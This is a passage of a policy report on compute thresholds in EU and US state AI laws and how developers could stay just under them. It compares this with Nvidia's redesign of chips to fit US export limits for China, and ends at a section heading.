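Above 10^25, the Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning roughly that it could do serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will cross. Since developers choose a model's size and data in advance, they will usually know before training ends. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. (The Commission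 can also designate models below the line.)

A developer above the line must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and tampering. Open-source models above the line lose their exemption. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. According to CSIS, the code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified experts.

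Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to every general-purpose model, so crossing 10^25 means more work for a developer but not a higher maximum fine per breach.

### Which computation the EU counts

The 10^25 line applies to cumulative compute. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, this includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data that a model produces).

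Counting synthetic data closes only a small part of the gap that distillation opens. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion parameters to write a trillion tokens for a smaller model to learn from. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the cost is

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23

This adds 8% of the threshold to the smaller model's total. If the larger model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, as in the example at the start of this report, its training used 45 times that amount. The recitals do not mention adding the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total.

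Computation that a model uses to answer customers' questions does not count either. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that none of the main threshold regimes attaches a duty to it. Ansari suggests that a developer might use 10^24 training operations, plus heavy computation at the time of use, to achieve what would otherwise take 10^26 training operations. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much a count of training operations could miss.

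Developers can estimate the total from the model's size and data, with C = 6ND, or from the chips they used. The chip method multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, their peak speed, and their utilisation, the share of that speed they achieve in practice. For 10,000 chips that run for 30 days at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the total is

10,000 × 2,592,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

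If the developer estimates utilisation at 38%, the total drops to about 9.8 × 10^24, just under the line. The Commission's guidelines allow any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25.

### The one-third rule

Many companies take another developer's model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than one third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 1.2 × 10^25, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is one third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

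The rule spares small companies from responsibility for a very large model they have barely changed, but it may leave a gap just above 10^25. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24. The resulting model has a total of 1.1 × 10^25, but the first company released a model below the line, and the second used less than a third of the original amount. Under the one-third rule alone, it is unclear which company would owe the heavier duties.

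### California's compute and revenue lines

SB 53 applies to "frontier models". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that because the number is fixed, more developers may cross it as computing power grows.

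A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. When it releases one, it must publish its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most companies would put nearly all of this on a product page anyway. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against certain employees who report dangers. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

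The company has many more duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must then write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, send the state regular summaries about internal use, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

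The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to these large developers. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations has a few duties, but the state can't seek this penalty if the start-up neglects them. Its main legal risk is a retaliation lawsuit from an employee. So the compute line is a steep notch only for companies that also exceed the revenue line.

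Even for a large company, crossing the threshold adds the most requirements the first time. The framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, so after the first, each new model mainly requires another transparency report and more risk assessments. The gas-guzzler tax, by contrast, applied to every car with low fuel economy, however many the manufacturer had already sold.

Companies can also shrink a notch by lobbying before a bill becomes law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers dropped independent audits, raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

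### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original act defined a large developer by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test and cut both maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to CSIS, an earlier version also covered distilled models whose computing cost at least $5 million, but lawmakers removed every reference to distillation.

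The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines a frontier model the same way California's law does. The duties are also similar, though developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme.

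The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. A large developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. In the engrossed bill, the General Assembly set the same penalties as New York, $1 million and $3 million.

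### How large is the jump?

None of the four laws states what compliance would cost, so the burden has to be judged from what developers must do and the penalties for not doing it. Supporters of SB 53, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, said the companies it covers were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A $1 million penalty is small next to that. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, it is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum penalty of 3% would be $300 million.

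The duties are also less of a burden than their length suggests for a company that already does most of what they require, because the burden F in the notch model includes only what a company would not otherwise have done. California's lawmakers noted in SB 53 that the major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily. For a leading developer in California, F may be little more than extra paperwork and the risk of a penalty if it breaks its own framework. A company that has never tested its models for catastrophic risk would have to set up a new process.

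The EU's required evaluations and Illinois's yearly audit probably add the most burden. Both require specialists, and an audit can find faults that the developer must publish.

### Who does the counting

In all four places the developer counts its own operations. The companies that rent out chips could check the total, as Heim and Koessler noted, but none of these laws requires them to report it.

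The EU has the strongest checks. Developers of general-purpose models must state the computational resources used in training in their technical documentation, and the Commission can demand that documentation. This requirement also covers many models below 10^25 FLOP, though not exempt open-source ones. The Commission can also demand access to a model and fine a company for supplying incorrect information.

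California does not require developers to report a compute figure. A developer below 10^26 operations files nothing, and one above it does not have to publish its total. The law's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and safety frameworks, but not operation counts. A developer that wrongly claimed to be below the threshold would still break the law by failing to publish the required documents. To prove that, the attorney general would need evidence of the true count, which might well come from an employee.

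New York's disclosure statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and Illinois's is much the same. Officials in both states can ask for more information in the statement, so they could add a compute figure, but only companies that consider themselves large frontier developers have to file it. Illinois's audit requirement has the same limitation, since a company that says it is below the line never hires an auditor.

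California's lawmakers seem to have noticed the problem. They told the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to aim for ones that outsiders can verify, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

For now, outsiders rely on estimates of training compute. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are almost certainly higher, because leading developers rarely publish enough information for an estimate.

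### Whose compute is it?

It is unclear whether SB 53 requires a company that fine-tunes someone else's open model to count the compute used to train the original. According to Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, the law seems to count all stages of training together. If so, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Alibaba's open model Qwen for customer service. Airbnb could not easily tell, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen.

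But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the line. Suppose the original model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and Airbnb added 10^22. The modified model is over the line, but Airbnb used less than a ten-thousandth of the total, so on the plainest reading it is not a frontier developer. The Illinois definition omits the words about what the person has used, which leaves slightly more room to count inherited compute.

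If companies inherit compute, the law covers firms that have little to do with developing AI. If they don't, Curl warns, AI companies such as Cursor and Harvey could fine-tune open models to offer products close to the frontier without being covered by the law. Curl suggests adding up all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. Officials would then have to decide what "substantial" means, and companies near that line would have a reason to describe themselves as something other than AI developers.

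A separate line for fine-tuning would be simpler. SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, had one. In the version that the same Assembly committee's *SB 1047* describes, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model was itself covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30% of the main line, close to the EU's one third.

Two companies might also try to stay under a threshold by splitting the training between them. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together but has no such provision for their compute. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which should stop two cooperating companies from each counting only half of a training run.

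Curl also asks whether a distilled model's compute should include the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from. The state laws don't address this, or the compute used to produce synthetic data. Lawmakers could settle both points by adding them to the list of computation that counts.

### Runs that fail

SB 53 covers a model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, but it does not address abandoned runs. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model, discards it after finding an error in the data, and trains a new one with 7 × 10^25. The two runs total 1.1 × 10^26. The most natural reading of the law counts only the 7 × 10^25 used to train the finished model, though the developer can't be sure.

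What counts is less clear if the developer goes back to a saved copy instead of starting again. If the error appeared after 3 × 10^25 operations and the developer resumed from there, that work still contributes to the final model, and only the last 10^25 operations were wasted. A count based on chip hours would probably include the wasted operations, while one based on the finished model's size and data would leave them out.

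A developer might also start a run meant to pass 10^26 operations and abandon it early. SB 53 covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use that much compute, so this developer may be covered even though no frontier model exists. Coverage would have little practical effect on a small company, because the transparency report is due only when it releases a model. Most of the doubt would go away if the law specified whether to count all the operations spent or only those that contributed to the final parameters.

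### What is one operation?

Numbers stored in 16 bits are more precise than numbers stored in 8 bits, but chips can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The state laws do not distinguish between the two, so taken literally, they count a 16-bit operation and an 8-bit operation the same.

A developer that counts operations from the model's size and data does not lower its total by switching to 8-bit numbers, because it performs the same number of operations, only faster. With the chip method, a developer that trained with 8-bit numbers but entered the chips' 16-bit speed would report 8 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.6 × 10^26. The report would be wrong, by mistake or on purpose, but an outsider who knew only the number of chips and the running time could not tell which speed was right. A law could require developers to state the precision they used, or convert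 every total to 16-bit equivalents.

Chips often multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single instruction. The usual formula, C = 6ND, counts this as two operations. The state laws don't define an operation, so someone could argue for counting it as one, which would halve the total. The EU AI Act is clearer because its definition covers any mathematical operation on floating-point numbers. But it leaves out integer operations, which the state laws include. Large training runs mostly use floating-point numbers, so this difference has had little practical effect so far.

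## What would a developer gain or lose by staying under a compute line?

Loose definitions make a compute threshold easier to game, but a developer also needs a reason to game it. Staying under the line saves compliance costs and some training costs, but it usually means a less capable model.

### Why cutting compute may defeat itself

Heim and Koessler argue that this loss of capability makes compute hard to game. As long as the training method stays the same, a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule probably also cuts the risk the rule is meant to address. They contrast this with rules based on test scores, where a developer could train a model to fail a particular test without losing the skill behind it. With compute, a developer can't skip a fifth of the training and keep everything the model would have learned from it. The developer loses little only if the cut is very small, just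 enough to get under the line.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, largely agrees, at least for developers of the most advanced models. But it warns that companies might find "creative ways" to account for their compute, and that data centres could move to places with weaker rules. Moving would achieve little under the EU and New York laws, which also cover models that companies train elsewhere but offer in those places. Creative accounting is a bigger problem for the self-defeat argument, because it lowers the compute count without making the model less capable.

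### Capability that the count misses

Training methods improve quickly. Hooker gives the example of Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that easily outperformed BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. Some of this progress comes from better data, since a model needs less text when the text is well chosen.

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), Dean Ball argues that AI companies try to use less compute whether or not a law mentions it, because compute costs money. He contrasts this with US rules that put heavier duties on larger banks. Banks generally want to grow, so a size threshold conflicts with their commercial interest, whereas a compute threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute.

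Ball is right about the direction of the incentive, but for the largest companies the law adds very little to it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. A method that cut this by 10% would save about $4 billion. If it also spared the company $10 million in compliance costs, the law would have raised the reward by 0.25%. Such a company would pursue efficiency just as hard without a threshold, so its efficiency gains are poor evidence of gaming.

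Post-training is harder to dismiss. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. They accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, but thought it unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling.

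Later models make that claim look too confident. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI also used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

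The EU and California both count post-training, so a developer can't keep operations out of the total by moving them from pre-training to reinforcement learning. But it may get more capability from each operation it reports.

A rule that covered only pre-training would have a much larger gap. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits that rely partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's position, a limit on that loss would therefore encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning.

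Loss is also easier to manipulate than compute. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it seem weaker than it was. Heim and Koessler say this kind of trick is not possible with compute.

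The count excludes the computation used to run a trained model. A developer could therefore train a smaller model and let it work longer on each answer, but it would pay for the extra work every time. If that added one cent per answer, a specialised product that gives a million answers a day would cost an extra $3.65 million a year, which might be less than the cost of compliance. For a consumer service that gives a billion answers a day, the extra cost would be $3.65 billion. A company with that many users may still let its model work longer because customers value the results, but it is unlikely to do so just to avoid compliance.

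Distillation can save far more training compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, using 3% of the training compute. Someone still has to train the larger model. If the same company trained it above the line, it already has most of the duties and gains little by keeping the smaller model below. A company that learns from somebody else's model may gain more, since it gets much of the capability without crossing the line itself.

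### How much progress does a smaller run cost?

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If they make training g times as efficient each year, a run of T operations in t years' time will be worth T × g^t operations today. A developer that cuts a run from C to T can therefore match the model it gave up once

T × g^t = C

t = ln(C/T) ÷ ln(g)

Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cuts it to 0.99 × 10^26 to stay under the American line. If efficiency triples each year, the delay is

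ln(1.2/0.99) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 0.175 years

or about two months. Cutting a run from 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 would cost about eighteen months.

Several estimates support a g of about 3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates g at about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites this figure along with two others. One is an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year. The other is a guess of 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study.

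Those figures may be too low now, partly because most older estimates do not fully capture post-training. In February 2026 Ho's best guess, with post-training included, was about 10, with an 80% chance that the true value was between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about 10 by looking for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. Its individual results ranged from 2 to 400, and it calls the method "quite unreliable".

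| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Delay from cutting 1.2 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26 | Delay from cutting 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 months | 28 months |
| 3 | 2.1 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 1 month | 8 months |
| 50 | 18 days | 5 months |

The highest estimates are the least convincing. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts g between 16 and 60 for later models that catch up with a given level of capability. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depended mostly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match them with much less compute, which is weak evidence of progress among the most efficient developers.

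At the low end, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or by a factor of about 1.9 a year. But they tested only pre-training, in runs of up to 10^19 operations, and did not include companies' private data and methods.

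Some improvements help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design. According to Ho, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern held at larger sizes, a developer that cut a run to a fifth of its compute would also lose about half the benefit of such a change. The formula would therefore understate the delay from a large cut, though the error would hardly matter for a cut of 17.5%.

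Progress may also have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. That alone does not give a new value of g, because larger runs also reduce loss. The research group METR, which published that analysis, separately estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. If efficiency gains came twice as fast as g = 10 implies, the delays would halve to about 15 days and four months.

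But a shorter delay does not make the developer more competitive, because its rivals use better methods too, and a rival with five times the compute keeps that advantage. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If two companies start at 10^26 and only one follows that trend, it will be using 25 times as much compute as the other after two years. With g = 10, the company that stayed at 10^26 would then need almost 17 more months to match the model its rival already has.

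A developer can therefore lose little by keeping one model under the line, but if it does so year after year while competitors keep scaling, it will fall far behind. Competitors may not keep scaling, though. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 Claude models took no more than 10^26 operations, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

### Is the delay worth the saving?

Since the laws don't state what compliance costs, suppose it takes 20 specialists at $500,000 a year each, or $10 million a year. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in a little over two hours. A company that size would be foolish to accept even a two-week delay to avoid that cost.

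The smaller run also saves money on chips. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, cutting 2.1 × 10^25 operations saves about $15 million. Epoch AI converts operations into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

If a chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, runs at 35% utilisation and costs $1.80 an hour, staying under the line saves about $30 million. That is more than the assumed compliance bill, but the developer presumably planned the larger run because it expected the extra operations to be worth at least what they cost. A small change to a run that is already near its most profitable size makes little difference to profit, and the same is true of a car's weight.

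The notch model shows how far a developer would go. Measure the size of the cut by ln(C/T), and suppose that halving a run would reduce profit by $100 million after the saving on chips. The loss from any cut, in millions of dollars, is then

208 × (ln(C/T))²

Shrinking a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP would cost the developer $7.7 million, less than the $10 million for compliance, so it would shrink the run. Shrinking one from 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 would cost about $540 million, so it would comply instead. The largest planned run worth cutting to 10^26 is about 1.25 × 10^26. If halving a run cost $1 billion, as it well might for a leading company, that limit would fall to about 1.07 × 10^26. The dollar figures are invented, but for a wide range of plausible ones, only developers already close to the line have a reason to shrink their runs.

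The motive to stay under the line is probably stronger for medium-sized companies that offer models in Europe, where the main line is ten times lower and small revenue does not exempt a developer from the heavier duties. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations cost about $8.4 million. They also report that the compute a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that trend has continued, the same run costs about $4 million in late 2026. A compliance bill of $2 million would then be half the cost of the run, and that share will keep rising as chips get cheaper unless compliance gets cheaper too.

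Such a company might not even need a smaller training run, because the European Commission allows a 30% margin of error, which is wider than the 17.5% cut. But the Commission may still designate the company's model if it is unusually capable.

### Do developers have the same motive as vehicle makers?

Truck makers and AI developers both choose the number the law measures when they plan a product, and both can usually change it slightly without losing much. Mack, for example, rated its MD6 truck five pounds below the licence limit. An AI developer has finer control because it can count operations during training and stop at any point. It therefore doesn't need the wide safety margin that a carmaker needs when it can't predict a car's weight exactly.

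Small changes may also be cheaper for AI developers than for carmakers. General Motors had to buy heavier parts to get its Big 10 pickup over 6,000 pounds, but a developer that trains for less time spends less.

A developer decides partly during training whether to stay under the line. Companies plan large runs carefully because these can occupy tens of thousands of chips, but they can change the plan. If a model turns out better than expected, the developer may decide that further training is worth the extra duties that come with crossing the line. A truck maker rarely learns anything halfway through production that would make it want a heavier truck.

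The line also limits any training a developer does after release. A model released at 9.9 × 10^25 operations can receive only 10^24 more, about 1% of its total, before it crosses the American line. A developer that wanted room for 14% more training would have to stop at about 8.8 × 10^25. At g = 10, stopping there instead of at the planned 1.2 × 10^26 means a delay of about seven weeks, compared with four weeks for stopping at 9.9 × 10^25. Without that room, the developer would have to stop improving the model or accept the duties later.

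The burden of compliance also differs between vehicle and AI rules. Emission rules made manufacturers fit a catalytic converter to each truck, and the gas-guzzler tax added at least $1,000 to every car it covered. AI laws mostly require a developer to test, document and disclose, at a cost that hardly depends on how many people use the model. A $10 million cost spread over 100 million users would be ten cents each. But a published risk assessment might help a competitor or a plaintiff, so the burden could be larger than the salaries of the people who write it.

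Few companies can afford to train such large models, and governments, journalists and rivals watch those companies closely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is very unlikely to lie to the government about it when it has a good chance of getting caught. That argument is persuasive about false reporting, but it does not rule out a lawful decision to train a slightly smaller model, which a company could announce without admitting why. The large US truck makers were also few and prominent, yet Ford and Chevrolet both sold pickups rated 50 pounds over the weight threshold.

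A developer that already has a model above the line gains much less by keeping another one under it, because most of the duties come with the first covered model. In the example where halving a run costs $100 million, if another covered model costs $2 million instead of $10 million, the largest run the developer would shrink to stay under the line falls from 1.25 × 10^26 to 1.10 × 10^26. To avoid the company-wide duties, the developer would have to keep every model under the line, including its best one. A truck maker, by contrast, could benefit immediately from putting one model on the favourable side of a weight limit, whatever the rest of its range weighed.

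## How did chip makers respond to performance limits in export rules?

Like a truck maker, a chip maker can gain immediately by getting one product under a regulatory limit. The United States restricted exports of fast chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has since responded several times by making chips that fall under the limits. This is the closest precedent for gaming a compute threshold, and the motive is unusually clear because Nvidia said it made the chips to meet the rules.

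### Two limits in 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. Its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted a chip only if it reached two limits at once.

The first was a limit of 4,800 on processing performance, which an exporter calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it worked on. A chip that did 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers reached the limit exactly, and so did one that did 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Because the formula includes bit length, a company can't lower the result just by counting operations at a different precision. The US state AI laws don't adjust for bit length.

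The second limit was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions. The transfer rate is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other processors. A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links can slow the whole run. Both limits apply to a chip's speed, whereas the compute thresholds in AI laws apply to the total computation used in training.

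BIS used the highest figures in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. An exporter needed a licence to send China a chip that reached both limits, and BIS would normally refuse to grant one.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. It did 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

312 × 16 = 4,992

and its links ran at exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia could have escaped by cutting the processing speed by about 4%. Instead it slowed the links to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a product guide, this was the only difference between the two chips.

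Nvidia also used slower links to make an exportable version of the newer H100, which scored about 15,840 and would have had to lose 70% of its processing speed to get under 4,800. The Chinese version, the H800, kept the H100's speed for AI work but had 400 GB/s links instead of 900 GB/s. It also lost nearly all its speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need and AI training hardly uses. The H100 could do 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, according to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPUs*, and the H800 could do about 1 trillion.

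Nvidia confirmed the A800 on 7 November 2022, a month after BIS released the rule. It had some warning because the government had restricted the A100 in late August. A company spokesperson, quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022), said the chip "meets the US Government’s clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Programmability mattered because BIS also restricted chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s.

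Nvidia could move this quickly because it did not need a new processor. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that the A800 looked like a repackaged A100. The A800 was also well below the limit of 600 GB/s. Nvidia's links come in steps of 50 GB/s, so the company could have offered 550. A researcher looking for bunching just under 600 would therefore have missed the clearest case of gaming in the market.

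Lam thought the slower links were a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. BIS concluded a year later that some chips outside its 2022 limits could be "nearly comparable" for training AI models. The later experience of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, supports BIS. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, after designing its software to work around the slow links.

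### A new metric in 2023

In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer-rate test, according to *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard. BIS kept the limit of 4,800 for processing, now called total processing performance (TPP). Without the transfer-rate test, the A800's TPP of 4,992 put it over the limit. Lenovo had withdrawn it from sale by 26 October, nine days after BIS released the new rule.

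BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it explained that this would stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining a larger number of smaller chips. The A100 has an area of 826 mm², so its density is about 6.04. If Nvidia had cut the design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well under the limit of 4,800. But its density would still be 6.04, so BIS would still restrict it.

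The revised rule for data-centre chips had two tiers:

| Requirement | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notification | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Notification | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

In the notification tier, an exporter to China had to tell BIS about the sale and wait 25 days while officials decided whether to object. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt if they were neither designed nor marketed for data centres. A chip maker could therefore avoid the notification and wait by calling a chip below that limit a gaming card.

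### The H20 and the RTX 4090D

Nvidia responded with three more data-centre chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. TweakTown reports that the company had planned to launch the H20 on 16 November 2023, a month after BIS released the rule, but delayed it. At the end of December Nvidia also announced the RTX 4090D, a Chinese version of its fastest gaming card. All four were just under one of the new limits.

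| Chip | Figure closest to a limit | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | TPP of 2,368 | 2,400 |
| L20 | Density of 3.14 | 3.2 |
| L2 | TPP of 1,544 | 1,600 |
| RTX 4090D | TPP of about 4,707 | 4,800 |

The three data-centre chips avoided even the notification tier. With a density of about 2.9, the H20 would have fallen into that tier if its TPP had been 32 points higher. It is hard to think of a technical reason for three chips to fall within 4% of three different legal limits.

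The ordinary RTX 4090 had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,285. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed exporters to use its notification process for gaming cards above 4,800, although HotHardware's *US Issues Apparent Warning To NVIDIA Over Redesigned Chip Shipments To China* called the RTX 4090 banned. Nvidia cut about 11% of the card's processing cores to avoid the 25-day wait and possible refusal that came with notification. It said it had consulted the government while designing the reduced version.

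Under the new metric, Nvidia had to give up more processing power when it redesigned its data-centre chips for export. The A800 was as fast as the A100 at processing, but the H20 had 85% less processing power than the H100, which made it much worse for training. Nvidia kept the H20 attractive with fast links to other chips, which BIS no longer measured, and fast memory, which BIS had never measured. The links ran at the full 900 GB/s, and the chip read its memory at 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100. Fast memory is useful for running a trained model because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly as it produces text.

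### "The very next day"

On 2 December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip companies against redesigning products around a "particular cut line" so that China could use them for AI. "I’m going to control it the very next day," she said, according to *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023). She added that BIS had a budget of only $200 million, about the cost of a few fighter jets.

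According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control*, Raimondo accepted that the government had traditionally set a limit in export controls and companies had designed products to just below it. She did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law, but she wanted government engineers to tell the companies' engineers which abilities the US meant to deny China. TechPowerUp reports that she softened her message after talks with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and said Nvidia could sell China chips for ordinary commercial use. Huang repeated that the company would comply.

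Nvidia sold the H20 in China from 2024. The government halted exports only in April 2025, about sixteen months after Raimondo's warning rather than the next day. Nvidia then took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell. The government reversed its decision three months after the halt, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### From limits to licences

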